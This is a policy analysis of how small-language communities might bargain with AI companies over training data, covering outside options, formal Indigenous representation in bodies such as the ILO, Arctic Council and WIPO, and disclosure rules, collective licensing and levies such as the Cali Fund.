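A ban on scraping raises the payment from 12.5 to 52.5 for the same recordings. Finding another buyer raises it by much less. The payment moves by half of any change in either side's outside option, and the ban lowers the buyer's (F) by 80, while a second buyer raises the community's (C) by only 10. The example assumes that the community can sell only once. Since data can be copied, the community might do better by selling to both buyers, if neither insists on exclusivity.

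The small language community gets nothing from the ban, because the company would pay at most 4 for recordings that are worth 5 to the community. This may be the right outcome if speakers prefer to keep the recordings. If they want a speech tool, someone else, such as a government or foundation, may have to pay for it.

A company can also offer the tool as part of the price. If the small language's speakers valued it at 3, a payment of 3 would leave each side better off by 1. But wanting the tool weakens a community's bargaining position. In the first row of the table, a tool worth 10 to speakers would cut the payment from 12.5 to 7.5, although they would still be better off overall.

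An equal split is generous to the community, since a large company usually has better lawyers and can wait longer. The example also assumes that the community bargains as a single group. If ten willing speakers could supply recordings worth 94 to the company after their fees, F would be 94 and the payment to the community would fall to 5.5, barely more than it gets by refusing.

### Ways around a refusal

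F would stay above zero under a scraping ban if companies could make the data themselves. If artificial text were worth 60 to the company in the example, the payment under a ban would be 22.5 instead of 52.5.

People who write in their own language produce text that companies can't easily manufacture, because machine translations carry over the names, places and assumptions of the English original. Translation does produce useful training text for some languages. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of text in 36 languages, mostly translated from English. In five languages with moderate or large amounts of text, models trained on the translations matched models trained on native text after about 72% fewer tokens. But models trained on native text did better on Norwegian questions about idioms and local knowledge.

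Text in smaller languages may be harder to replace, because a company needs a decent translation system before it can translate English into them. *BhashaKritika* (2025) presents artificial text as a viable substitute for web text in Indian languages when web text is scarce, but the evidence for this is thin. On a test with two possible answers per question, where guessing would score about 50%, a small model with extra training on artificial text scored 51.2%, and one trained again on the same web text scored 50.9%.

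Developers can also get around a refusal by using published books, because speakers who refuse to record can't withdraw a grammar that a linguist has already published. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) tests whether software can turn the example sentences in a grammar book into a larger training set. Its three languages include Mandan, from North Dakota, and Tuatschin, a dialect of Romansh in Switzerland. Each book supplied only 750 to 900 sentences with translations.

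Models can also transfer what they learned from one language to another. The system that Keren and colleagues built needs only a handful of transcribed recordings, which a company could get from one willing speaker or an old archive. But the community could also use Meta's free model this way, so its outside option improves too. If F and C rise by the same amount, the payment in the example stays the same, and both sides have less reason to make a deal.

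### When speakers disagree

Refusal can deprive speakers of tools they want, and some lose more than others. A Suba speaker with good English can dictate a message in English, while an older relative who reads neither language may need a phone that understands Suba. AIthropology Lab recounts that when Kiado Cruz, a Zapotec researcher in Mexico, spoke to an AI assistant in Zapotec, it apologised for not understanding. Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, an Ayuujk linguist, opposes turning Indigenous languages into vehicles for capitalism, but also worries about a purism that would paralyse efforts to revive them.

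Families can also disagree about recording their language. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute (2026), Chenai Chair, who leads the Masakhane African Languages Hub, describes younger people who want to record their language to feel closer to relatives, and elders who say "absolutely not". Chair thinks project teams should record a community's refusal clearly and respect it, but has no settled answer on who owns a language and can give permission. Local leaders often have to approve a project, and in some places social norms keep women from taking part, so a leader's answer may not match the women's.

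Some disagreements are about particular uses of data, and conditions on use can help with those. The Masakhane hub's principles limit the use of data to purposes contributors agreed to, according to Research ICT Africa's *Architecting African linguistic sovereignty*. Under such a rule, people who want a health service in their language but fear surveillance could agree to make recordings for the health service and forbid their use for surveillance.

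If one person wants to share their own voice and a neighbour wants the language kept out of AI altogether, no condition can satisfy both. Smart and colleagues note that some local ideas of ownership cover a whole language and every use of it, which would give the neighbour a say over other people's recordings. The law generally doesn't recognise such a claim, so the person who wants to share usually prevails.

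## Where do communities already have a formal voice in international bodies?

Workers' and employers' delegates have voted on international labour treaties since 1919, and six Indigenous organisations sit with ministers at the Arctic Council. AI forums give communities no comparable role. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway told a UN panel that Indigenous peoples "remain largely underrepresented" in the processes that shape AI rules, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript.

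The table compares seven bodies that give seats or speaking rights to groups other than states. Nobody designed any of them for language communities.

| Body | Who chooses the representatives | Speak and propose text? | Vote or block? | Who pays for attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Organization | Governments, in agreement with the main unions and employers' associations | Yes | Yes, workers and employers each have a quarter of the votes | The delegate's government |
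| Arctic Council | Six Indigenous organisations choose their own | Yes | No, but states must consult them | The organisations, with government grants and a small shared fund |
| WIPO committee on traditional knowledge | Accredited organisations choose their own | Yes, but a state must support the text | No | The organisations, or a voluntary fund |
| Biodiversity convention's body on Indigenous peoples and local communities | Indigenous peoples, region by region | Yes, but states decide what stays in | No | Partly a voluntary fund |
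| UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues | Governments nominate eight of its 16 experts; a UN official appoints the other eight after consulting Indigenous organisations | Yes, the experts write recommendations | Only over the Forum's own advice | The UN for the experts; a voluntary fund for some other participants |
| UN climate platform's working group | Indigenous peoples choose seven members and states choose seven | Yes | Only over the group's own work | The UN climate secretariat, as far as funds allow |
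| Civil society mechanism, Committee on World Food Security | Farmers', Indigenous and other groups choose their own | Yes | No | Mostly voluntary donors |

### The International Labour Organization: a vote

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, writes treaties on working conditions. Each member state sends two government delegates, one worker delegate and one employer delegate to the annual conference. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government.

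A treaty needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If everybody votes, the workers can block one by winning over slightly more than a sixth of the government delegates. They have more weight in the committees that draft the text, where governments, employers and workers each hold a third of the voting power and a simple majority decides. There the workers can win with just over half of the government vote, even if every employer opposes them.

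A government appoints its country's worker delegate to the International Labour Conference, but it must do so in agreement with the most representative unions. In 1921 the Dutch government appointed a candidate supported by three smaller union federations but not by the largest one. The largest federation objected, and the dispute led to the first advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, in 1922. The court sided with the government because the three smaller federations together had more members than the largest one. The rule does less for workers where the state controls the unions, as in China, where the delegate comes from the only federation the law allows.

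The government also pays for the whole delegation. The ILO's constitution discourages it from saving money by leaving the workers' delegate at home. If a state sends an employers' delegate without a workers' delegate, the employers' delegate may speak but not vote.

#### Domestic workers, 2011

In 2011 the conference adopted a treaty on the rights of domestic workers, such as cleaners and nannies, by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions. The employers' group had argued for a non-binding recommendation instead. The sociologist Jennifer Fish, who followed the campaign, gives much of the credit in *Domestic Workers of the World Unite!* (2017) to the domestic workers who came to Geneva, some as members of union delegations. Adelle Blackett, a legal scholar who advised the ILO on the text, describes the negotiations in *Everyday Transgressions* (2019).

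The treaty would have passed without the workers' votes. The ILO had 183 member states at the time, so at most 183 of the 396 votes in favour came from worker delegates, and without them the result would still have been at least 213 to 16. The workers' votes mattered more in the drafting committee and, before that, in the ILO's Governing Body, which sets the conference agenda and where workers hold 14 of the 56 seats. The conference had a text to vote on only because the Governing Body agreed in 2008 to put domestic work on the 2010 agenda.

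#### Contract labour, 1998

With the same voting rights, the workers' group failed to secure a treaty on contract labour. It wanted to protect people who work for a company without being its employees. Employers replied that the draft would interfere with ordinary business contracts, and too few governments sided with the workers. The conference gave up on the treaty in 1998, after two years of negotiation, and in 2006 adopted only a non-binding recommendation on a related subject.

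Guy Standing, an economist who spent three decades at the ILO, argued in a 2008 article that the organisation was built around employees with steady jobs and served other workers badly. Street vendors and home workers often have no union, so they depend on other people's unions to speak for them.

Indigenous peoples had no votes when the ILO revised its treaty on Indigenous and tribal peoples in 1989, and they spoke partly in time that the workers' group gave them. Many wanted a right to refuse projects on their land, but the treaty only requires governments to consult them with the aim of reaching agreement or consent.

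### The Arctic Council: a right to be consulted

Eight states founded the Arctic Council in 1996 to cooperate on the environment and development, and they decide by consensus. Six Indigenous organisations, including the Inuit Circumpolar Council and the Saami Council, sit alongside the states as Permanent Participants. They can speak, propose projects and suggest agenda items, and the states must consult them fully before deciding.

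An organisation qualifies if it represents one people living in several Arctic states or several peoples living in a single state. The states decide who meets the test, and they must always outnumber the Permanent Participants. There are eight states, so only one more organisation could join.

The Arctic law scholars Timo Koivurova and Leena Heinämäki argued in a 2006 article in *Polar Record* that the duty to consult comes close to a veto if all the Permanent Participants reject a proposal. That seems right for ordinary business, because ministers would be embarrassed to announce an Arctic project that every Indigenous organisation present opposed.

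#### The European Union's application, 2009

The EU applied for observer status at the Arctic Council while it was preparing a ban on seal products. Inuit leaders said the ban would ruin their market, even though it exempted seals hunted by Inuit. In 2009 Canada objected to the application because of the ban, and the Council did not admit the EU. Ministers put off a final decision again in 2013.

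The Inuit couldn't have done this alone, because blocking an observer takes an objection from one of the eight states, and a Permanent Participant's objection isn't enough. Canada also had its own commercial seal hunters to protect, so Inuit objections were only part of the reason.

#### The pause of 2022

In March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the other seven states suspended their participation in the Arctic Council. They reportedly did not consult the Permanent Participants first, although the decision halted work that those organisations had helped to plan. The duty to consult seems to have given the organisations little protection when the states considered a decision urgent.

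The invasion also exposed a weakness in how the Council seats Indigenous peoples. RAIPON, which represents the Indigenous peoples of Russia's north, publicly supported the war. Russia's justice ministry had suspended the association in 2012, and the following year its members elected a president from the ruling party. The Council's rules let RAIPON choose its own leaders but can't protect it from the Russian government.

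The six organisations also have trouble covering all of the Council's work. The Council has six working groups, and a foreign ministry can send a different official to each. A Permanent Participant with only a few staff has to choose which groups to attend.

### WIPO: a right to propose text that a state must support

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the UN agency for patents, copyright and trademarks. Its committee on genetic resources, traditional knowledge and folklore first met in 2001. Many developing countries wanted to stop companies from patenting uses of genetic resources (plants, animals and microbes with useful genes) that local people had known for generations.

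Indigenous organisations can become accredited observers, speak, and propose wording, but their wording stays in the draft only if at least one state supports it. Since 2005 a voluntary fund has paid for some of them to travel, but it has often been short of money.

In February 2012, Indigenous observers at WIPO's committee on traditional knowledge stopped participating actively in the session to protest how little influence they had. The states carried on negotiating. By contrast, a walkout by all the worker delegates at the ILO's conference would remove a quarter of the votes. *Protecting Traditional Knowledge* (2017), edited by Daniel Robinson, Ahmed Abdel-Latif and Pedro Roffe, covers the committee's negotiations in detail, including the Indigenous observers' role.

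#### The 2024 treaty

WIPO's members adopted a treaty by consensus on 24 May 2024, 25 years after Colombia first proposed such a rule. The United States and Japan had opposed a binding rule for years, but in 2022 the other members agreed to call a final conference.

The treaty requires patent applicants to disclose where their material or knowledge came from. Suppose a company applies to patent a medicine based on what Suba healers know about a local plant. In a country that has joined the treaty, the company would have to name the plant's country of origin and the people who provided the knowledge. If it doesn't know, it can say so.

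The duty has several limits:

- The company need not show that the healers agreed or received anything.
- Patent offices need not check whether the disclosure is true.
- A country generally can't cancel a patent because the company failed to disclose, unless the company meant to deceive.
- The treaty doesn't apply to applications filed before the country joined.

It takes effect three months after the fifteenth state joins.

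Indigenous observers deserve some credit for the treaty's wording, which names Indigenous peoples as providers of knowledge, separately from the state they live in, and acknowledges the UN declaration on their rights in the preamble. But the disclosure rule came from developing countries, which would probably have insisted on it even without the observers. Indigenous representatives also asked for a duty to obtain free, prior and informed consent, but the states left it out.

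The treaty doesn't cover language data. The committee's separate draft on "traditional cultural expressions" would come closer, since versions of it mention stories, songs, words and names. It has not become a treaty after more than two decades of meetings.

### The biodiversity convention: a permanent body

The Convention on Biological Diversity has 196 parties, nearly all of them states. In Article 8(j), they promise, subject to national law, to respect the knowledge of Indigenous and local communities "embodying traditional lifestyles" and to encourage fair sharing of the benefits from its use. That wording would exclude most Telugu speakers, whose lifestyles are not traditional in this sense.

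For more than two decades, a temporary working group dealt with Article 8(j). It met 12 times and sent the parties over 70 recommendations, according to the *Summary report, 20–30 October 2025* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks. The group's last meeting, in 2023, included a discussion of how languages help pass traditional knowledge from one generation to the next.

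#### What Indigenous negotiators won before 2024

The clearest success is the Nagoya Protocol, which states adopted under the convention in 2010. It requires states to take measures, in line with their own law, so that people who use traditional knowledge about genetic resources first get the consent or approval of the communities that hold it. In their history of the negotiations, Kabir Bavikatte and Daniel Robinson (2011) credit Indigenous and local representatives with much of this language. These representatives had no vote, but sympathetic states took up their wording.

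The phrase "in line with their own law" was a concession to states. A state whose law gives communities no such right can argue that it has little to do. In a 2013 article in *Environmental Politics*, the political scientist Elsa Reimerson found that the convention as a whole gives Indigenous peoples a place mainly as traditional guardians of nature, which leaves less room for them as peoples with political claims.

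#### A new body without rules

In November 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, the parties replaced the working group with a permanent body and agreed on how a fund for genetic data would work. Mongabay's *Indigenous leaders assess outcomes on equity at biodiversity COP* (2024) reported that Indigenous delegates celebrated the new body, but that one of them warned that states still had to define its structure. The parties had created it in a last-minute compromise because they couldn't agree on its rules. Until they did, it would use the rules of the convention's scientific body and the practices of the old working group, according to slides from the Convention on Biological Diversity (2025).

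The body first met in Panama City in October 2025. Gunn-Britt Retter, an Indigenous representative from the Arctic, co-chaired the meeting with Colombia, and representatives from six other regions acted as "Friends of the Bureau" (the Bureau is the group that organises the meeting). Russia insisted that these six had no decision-making power, but one of them, Lucy Mulenkei of Kenya, co-chaired the group of delegates who negotiated the body's rules. Chairs can't impose wording, but they can choose who speaks next and when to propose a compromise.

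The negotiators didn't reach an agreement. Diplomats put square brackets around words they haven't agreed on, and the entire text of the rules was still in brackets when the Panama talks ended. Many governments wanted a state-led process. Indigenous delegates wanted to choose their own representatives through the seven regions that Indigenous peoples use at the UN, which differ from the UN's five groups of states. The Sámi, for example, live in four countries but belong to one Arctic region, so no single government can easily control who speaks for them.

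The body adopted six recommendations, but several contained brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Indigenous delegates failed to get the parties to recognise Indigenous traditional territories as a category of conservation separate from national parks and other protected areas. Many governments didn't want to reopen targets they had settled in 2022, and the wording stayed in brackets.

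#### Yerevan, October 2026

The parties approved the rules a year later, at their conference in Yerevan. PAN.am's *COP17 approves operating rules for Indigenous Peoples body* (2026) reports that Armenia's environment minister, who presided, called the decision historic. Mongabay's *Indigenous peoples and local communities solidify decision-making powers at COP17* (2026) reports that the body is now fully operational.

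The body gives advice and the parties decide, so "decision-making powers" is too strong a description. A summary of the Mongabay article by the news site Goodlede describes formal roles in advising governments, drafting decisions and developing guidelines. The rules don't explicitly recognise the seven regions, although the Indigenous negotiators believe they can still use their own ways of choosing representatives. Drafting matters a good deal in practice, because delegates who are short of time tend to argue about the text in front of them instead of writing a new one.

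Some Indigenous leaders were much less pleased. Eirik Larsen, who heads the Saami Council's human rights unit, saw in the negotiations "a coordinated attack" on Indigenous peoples' special legal position (Westerlund, 2026, *Var COP17 ett historiskt genombrott för urfolk*, in the Swedish newspaper Syre).

The complaint resembles an older dispute about the phrase "Indigenous peoples and local communities". The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) advises against treating the two as a single category, because Indigenous peoples have specific rights in international law. In Panama, African governments refused to separate them. Brazil, speaking for the BRICS countries, also objected to the Forum's advice. A broad category lets more communities in, including some that their governments don't recognise as Indigenous. But if a government dislikes an Indigenous people's claims, it can also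 use the broad category to consult a more agreeable "local community" instead.

The question of who counts also came up outside the conference hall, where Armenians displaced from Artsakh (Nagorno-Karabakh) protested and described themselves as Indigenous. According to PAN.am, the organisers refused to give their civil society groups a separate pavilion.

### Equal seats on a body with little power

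Indigenous peoples hold half the seats in the climate platform's working group, a larger share than workers have at the ILO. The group decides by consensus, so its seven Indigenous members can block anything in its work plan, but not in the climate treaties. Governments extended the group's mandate at their 2024 climate conference (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2024). Yet Eco-Business' *‘COP30 is not over’* describes an Indigenous movement in Brazil that has no seat at the negotiating table and relies on marches and its own policy proposals.

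The Permanent Forum has a broader remit but is similarly limited. Its experts can make recommendations on anything from health to languages, and UN agencies and governments may ignore them, as the dispute in Panama showed. In 2026 the Forum asked UN agencies and others to fund meetings where Indigenous delegates can prepare, according to ECOSOC's *Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues* (2026). Seat counts don't show how prepared delegates are. Government delegates arrive with instructions that a ministry has worked on for weeks, while Indigenous delegates from different countries may first meet the day before the session.

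The food committee's mechanism has perhaps the best rules for a group without a vote. Civil society groups choose their own representatives, who can join the negotiations at any stage and propose changes, but only governments take the final decision. The civil society groups helped write the committee's 2012 guidelines on rights to land, fisheries and forests. The guidelines are voluntary, which probably made governments more willing to share the drafting.

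### The UN talks on Indigenous participation

Indigenous peoples have been seeking their own status across the UN because the consultative status it gives non-governmental organisations does not suit elected public bodies such as the Sámi Parliament.

Governments promised at a world conference in 2014 to consider the matter, according to the United Nations. In 2017 they planned three years of hearings, after which the General Assembly would consider possible measures in its 2020–21 session (IISD, 2017). A 2024 United Nations draft aimed for a decision by September 2025, but that date passed as well.

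The latest resolution postpones the matter again. It passed in the summer of 2026 by 139 votes to three, with six abstentions, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript. It gives no one a new right to speak or vote. IISD (2026) sets out what happens instead:

- **Before September 2028:** the secretary-general collects information on barriers to participation, such as language and cost.
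- **2029:** governments and Indigenous representatives attend a workshop of up to three days.
- **Between September 2029 and September 2031:** the Assembly's president appoints two diplomats and two Indigenous advisers to lead further talks.

So the next round of negotiations will start at least 15 years after the original promise. Some of the preparation will repeat earlier work, since the UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2024) has already compiled the existing procedures and their gaps.

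The UN secretariat estimated that the preparation would cost about $310,000 over three years and warned that it might not have the money. The United States voted against the resolution. It complained of "costly workshops", but its main objection was that the resolution was an attempt to give groups outside government a "quasi-sovereign status". New Zealand and Iran abstained.

Several governments voted in favour but with reservations that would remove much of the idea's substance. Russia said that states must keep the key role in selecting "genuine representatives" of Indigenous peoples. India said that all its people at independence and all their descendants are Indigenous, so the main provisions don't apply to India. On that view, India's tribal peoples, who number more than 100 million, would gain nothing.

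Supporters had reasons to accept a weak text. Canada, speaking for 16 countries, welcomed the workshop and the advisers as practical steps, and Guatemala valued keeping the subject on the Assembly's agenda. A vote on full rights in 2026 might well have failed, or passed without the support of the governments whose Indigenous peoples need those rights most.

It is not yet settled who would get the new status, who would decide, and whether it would allow people to take part in negotiations. Native News Online listed these questions before an earlier workshop in Geneva. A Canadian official told the site that some governments were "not excited" about the idea.

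### Which right made the most difference?

The vote made the most difference, mainly because the ILO gives workers a vote in the body that sets the agenda and in the committees that write the text. By the final vote on domestic workers, the outcome was no longer in doubt. With a vote only at the end, workers would have had much less influence, because they could only have accepted or rejected a text written by others on a subject others had chosen.

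Groups without a vote got results when a state took up their cause. Canada did so for the Inuit at the Arctic Council, and developing countries did so for Indigenous negotiators in the talks on the Nagoya Protocol. The right to propose text helps groups win this support, because a sympathetic diplomat is more likely to back specific wording than a general complaint. But the group still gets only what the state is willing to push for. At WIPO, that included naming the source of knowledge but not consent.

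The other rights are of little use without the right to choose one's own representatives, though that right alone did not decide any of these cases. If a government picks the worker delegate, it gives itself a third vote. So Russia's remark about "genuine representatives" matters more than its vote in favour.

Some of what workers have achieved at the ILO surely comes from leverage they already had, rather than from their vote. When governments granted them the vote in 1919, unions had millions of members and could stop trains and mines, and many governments feared a revolution like Russia's. Indigenous organisations have seldom been able to threaten disruption on that scale, which may explain both why they have no vote and why they have won less.

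## How could companies be made to ask and pay for language data?

A levy on companies' revenue, required by law in a large market, is probably the most practical way to make them pay for language data. Making them ask permission would take a separate rule on consent. The most similar existing levy, the Cali Fund for digital genetic data, is voluntary and had received $7,085 by October 2026.

### Disclosure of training sources

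A community can't negotiate over data if it doesn't know that a company has it. A disclosure law could work like this:

1. Before selling a model, the developer files a record of how much text and speech it used in each language, where the material came from and on what terms.
2. A regulator publishes the record and can inspect the training data to check it.
3. A developer that leaves something out pays a fine or has to withdraw the model.

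The EU already requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but they list only their largest sources overall, so a Māori radio station is unlikely to appear. A regulator could fix this by asking for the largest sources in each language. Te Hiku Media would have learned from such a list where OpenAI got its 1,381 hours of Māori audio. The list would contain mistakes, because the software that sorts data by language often mislabels data in small languages.

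Companies argue that their sources are trade secrets. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work*, Gurumurthy (2026), of the UN working group on data governance, proposes narrowing trade-secret protection for datasets. A milder option would let the regulator see everything but publish only the names of the sources.

### A consent requirement

A law on consent would have to specify whom a company asks and what happens if nobody answers. Consent is easiest to seek from a people with its own council, because the company can write to the council, explain the intended use and wait for a decision. Telugu speakers have no council, so the law could instead require a public notice and a waiting period during which speakers or their associations could object.

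How the rules treat a community's silence matters because, for most of the world's 7,000 languages, nobody would reply to a company's letter. If silence counts as refusal, companies lose access to nearly all small languages, including many whose speakers want the technology. Treating it as consent would change little except for the few communities organised enough to object.

Governments disagree about whether communities should have a say. In their submissions to the UN working group, Canada and Finland rely mainly on individuals' control over their own data, according to Gurumurthy. The digital-rights group Derechos Digitales replies that individual consent can't protect knowledge that a community holds together. Iran argues that societies have collective rights over their data, but these rights would help Kurdish speakers in Iran only if "society" meant them and not the Iranian state.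 Gurumurthy wants communities to have a right to opt out of datasets.

A consent rule also needs a remedy for data that companies have already copied. One drastic remedy is to make a company delete the models it trained on the data. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo app that had trained facial-recognition models on users' photos without proper consent. A court could order the same for a speech model, although nobody could recall copies that other people had downloaded.

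The biodiversity convention shows how easily companies can avoid consent rules when material can be copied. Under the convention's Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants to study a plant may need permission from the country and community it comes from. But researchers upload genetic sequences to public databases, and a company can download a sequence without needing the plant itself. States disagreed for years over whether the protocol covered such downloads. In 2022 they agreed that companies would pay into a common fund for using digital sequence data instead of negotiating over each sequence.

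### Collective licensing

Songwriters can't negotiate with every radio station, so they join a collecting society. The society sells each station one licence for all its members' songs, then divides the fees according to what the stations play. In September 2025 the Swedish society STIM began offering a licence of this kind for training AI on music.

A language body could do the same for writers, broadcasters and people who have made recordings:

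1. Rights holders authorise the body to negotiate for them.
2. The body agrees on a price and conditions with a company.
3. The company gets one contract covering the whole collection.
4. The body divides the money, or spends it on something the members have chosen.

Because the members sell together, a company can't play them off against each other. But competition law often forbids sellers from agreeing on prices, so a new body might need an exemption.

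The Nordic countries use extended collective licensing, which suits scattered speakers better because a society that represents a substantial share of rights holders can also license the works of people who never joined, unless they opt out. A Telugu writers' association, for example, wouldn't have to find every Telugu blogger. Small languages can also benefit from having few publishers, who are easier to organise. Denmark's news publishers formed a joint organisation in 2021 to negotiate with technology companies, and a company that wants current Danish news has few other places to get it.

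Collective licensing pays people who own copyrights, which leaves out most speakers. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office qualified, so a Telugu novel published only in India would almost certainly have earned its author nothing. Money from licensing Suba text would probably go to the Bible publisher. Paying the language community itself would require a new legal right, which no country seems to have created.

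### A data commons

Contributors to a data commons choose who governs the shared collection. The governing body might give schools free access, charge companies and refuse uses such as surveillance. A single community can set similar terms through its own licence, as Te Hiku Media does, but a commons lets several communities share the cost of lawyers and servers. Teams in the New Commons Incubator are designing such arrangements.

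Gurumurthy opposes opening such collections to everyone without conditions, because those with the most computing power gain the most from them. The alternative is "bounded openness", with rules on fair reuse, records of where data goes and a duty to return some of the value to the public.

Enforcing those rules is hard. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, found that the lasting ones usually had clear boundaries and ways to monitor users. Farmers can often see a neighbour taking too much water, but nobody can see a company train a model on a copy of a dataset. A commons could avoid this problem by keeping the recordings on its own servers and making companies train there, but it would then need far more computers than most communities can afford.

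A commons also controls only what is in it. Companies that find scraped audio good enough have no reason to apply.

### A levy: the Cali Fund

Under a levy, companies pay a fixed share of their income into a fund instead of negotiating with each community. The parties to the biodiversity convention created the Cali Fund for genetic sequence data in November 2024. It is the closest comparison for language data because companies that use genetic sequences, like AI developers, download what others have put online for free.

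#### The formula

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), companies in certain industries should pay if they use genetic data, directly or indirectly, and exceed at least two of three thresholds:

- total assets of $20 million;
- sales of $50 million;
- profit of $5 million.

These figures are averages over the previous three years. A company above them should pay 1% of its profit or 0.1% of its revenue each year. The text seems to let the company choose, so a company whose profit is more than 10% of its revenue would save money by paying on revenue, and one whose profit is less than 10% would save by paying on profit. The industries include drugs, cosmetics, plant breeding and AI services related to genetic data. Public databases and public research institutions don't have to pay.

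At least half of the money should support needs that Indigenous peoples and local communities have identified themselves. The text qualifies this with "where appropriate" and makes it subject to national law, so a government may be able to spend less.

#### Why the fund is nearly empty

The decision says companies "should" pay, and it only invites governments to encourage them. The fund's designers had mentioned a possible $1 billion a year. By the end of 2025, the fund had received $1,000 from a single contributor, the British firm TierraViva AI, and had distributed no money, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026). By 20 October 2026, two more firms had contributed, bringing the total to $7,085, and another two had pledged $3,571, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026).

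Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, told the news agency AFP that a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't. A law could make all of them pay, but Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet said no country has one or is discussing one. The United States, home to many of the largest drug and biotechnology companies, isn't a party to the convention.

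Companies also want to know how the fund will spend their money and whether they might have to pay again under national laws. The international drug industry federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and rests on wrong assumptions about how companies discover medicines. *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules* (Sherrington and Healy, 2026) found from documents that the federation also lobbied for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale.

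Developing countries also have complaints. In August 2026, more than 70 of them called for the convention's parties to review the fund's founding documents, including an agreement between its secretariat and several UN bodies, according to Ramakrishnan (2026) in *CBD*.

At their October conference in Yerevan, the parties approved all the major texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The president's draft decision on the fund, also titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, would keep the same rates and set up a working group to report to the next conference, in 2028. Until then, the fund could pay out only if it reached $150 million, about 21,000 times what it had received. If the parties kept that condition, Indigenous peoples are unlikely to receive any money before 2028.

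### When companies do pay: flu viruses

Drug companies have paid far more under an older scheme, because they needed something they couldn't download. In early 2007 Indonesia announced that it had stopped sending bird flu samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO). It complained that companies used such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework under which companies that use its flu laboratories pay a combined $28 million a year. Companies that receive samples also sign contracts promising benefits such as vaccines in a pandemic.

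Governments are now trying to extend this idea to other dangerous pathogens. The World Health Assembly adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but postponed a central part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, countries would quickly share pathogens and their genetic sequences, and would get quick and fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. They were still working on the annex at their eighth meeting in September, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026), and now aim to finish it for the assembly in May 2027.

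At least in the first year of talks, the main dispute was over what companies must promise and when. Many developing countries, including the African group, wanted companies to sign binding contracts before getting samples or sequences, and wanted databases to register their users. The EU and other governments with large drug industries worried that such conditions would slow research in an emergency, and preferred to leave more to voluntary agreement.

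The dispute over registration matters for language data too, because nobody can charge a company for using a collection that it can download anonymously. Indonesia had leverage because flu viruses keep changing, so last year's sample is no substitute for this year's. Languages change much more slowly, so a ten-year-old recording of Suba is still useful.

### What a levy on AI companies would raise

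Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1%, it would have owed $17 million for the quarter, or about $2,400 per language if divided equally among 7,000 languages.

The other half of the formula, 1% of profit, would have raised nothing, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. Many AI companies spend heavily to grow, so a levy on profit would miss some of the largest users of language data for years. Revenue is also harder to reduce through accounting than profit is. A levy on revenue is tougher on a young company that is losing money, but size thresholds like the Cali Fund's would exempt most start-ups in Nairobi.

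#### Who would get the money

The table divides the same $17 million in three ways. The division by speakers counts each of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people once, under one first language. The division by data uses OBDILCI's estimates of each language's share of web pages as a rough guide to what companies took.

| Language | Equal share per language | By speakers | By data supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
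| English (about 390 million first-language speakers) | $2,400 | $810,000 | $3.4 million |
| German (about 80 million) | $2,400 | $170,000 | $370,000 |
| Telugu (81 million) | $2,400 | $170,000 | $100,000 |
| A language with 10,000 speakers and nothing online | $2,400 | $20 | $0 |

Dividing the fund equally among languages would favour places with many small ones. Papua New Guinea, which has about 840 languages, would receive around $2 million, or 12% of the fund, though it has about 0.1% of the world's people. Equal shares would also reward anyone who persuaded SIL, which administers the standard list of language codes, to list a dialect as a separate language.

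Paying languages in proportion to the data they supplied comes closest to compensation for what companies took, but most of the money goes to languages that AI already serves well. Some small languages would still get more this way than from an equal split. If a fund divided its money by the amount of audio in each language in Whisper's training data, Māori would get about $34,500, or 14 times an equal share, because OpenAI had found so much Māori audio.

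The Cali Fund has the same difficulty. Its founding decision lists biodiversity, the geographical origin of the data and each country's needs as criteria for sharing the money. *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a paper from the London School of Economics, finds that these criteria point in different directions, so that choices which look technical decide who gains. In the Yerevan draft, the temporary formula divides money among developing countries as follows:

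- 20% in equal shares;
- 10% according to income per person, with poorer countries getting more;
- 70% according to an index of biodiversity.

The formula leaves out where the data came from, perhaps because the records are poor. According to the founding decision, they are often incomplete. A language fund would need the disclosure law described above before it could pay for data supplied.

Grants would probably do more good than fixed shares, because $2,400 per language wouldn't pay for much recording, transcription and software. As grants, $17 million could fund 68 projects at $250,000 each, the maximum that Microsoft and its partners offered for African languages in 2026. But then a committee would decide which languages to help, and most would get nothing in any given year.

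### Proposals for an AI fund

Olofsson noted that proposals for a "Multilingual AI Fund" had entered policy discussions by April 2026. No detailed plan seems to be public, so it is unclear whether companies would have to pay or whether language communities would have any say in how the money is spent.

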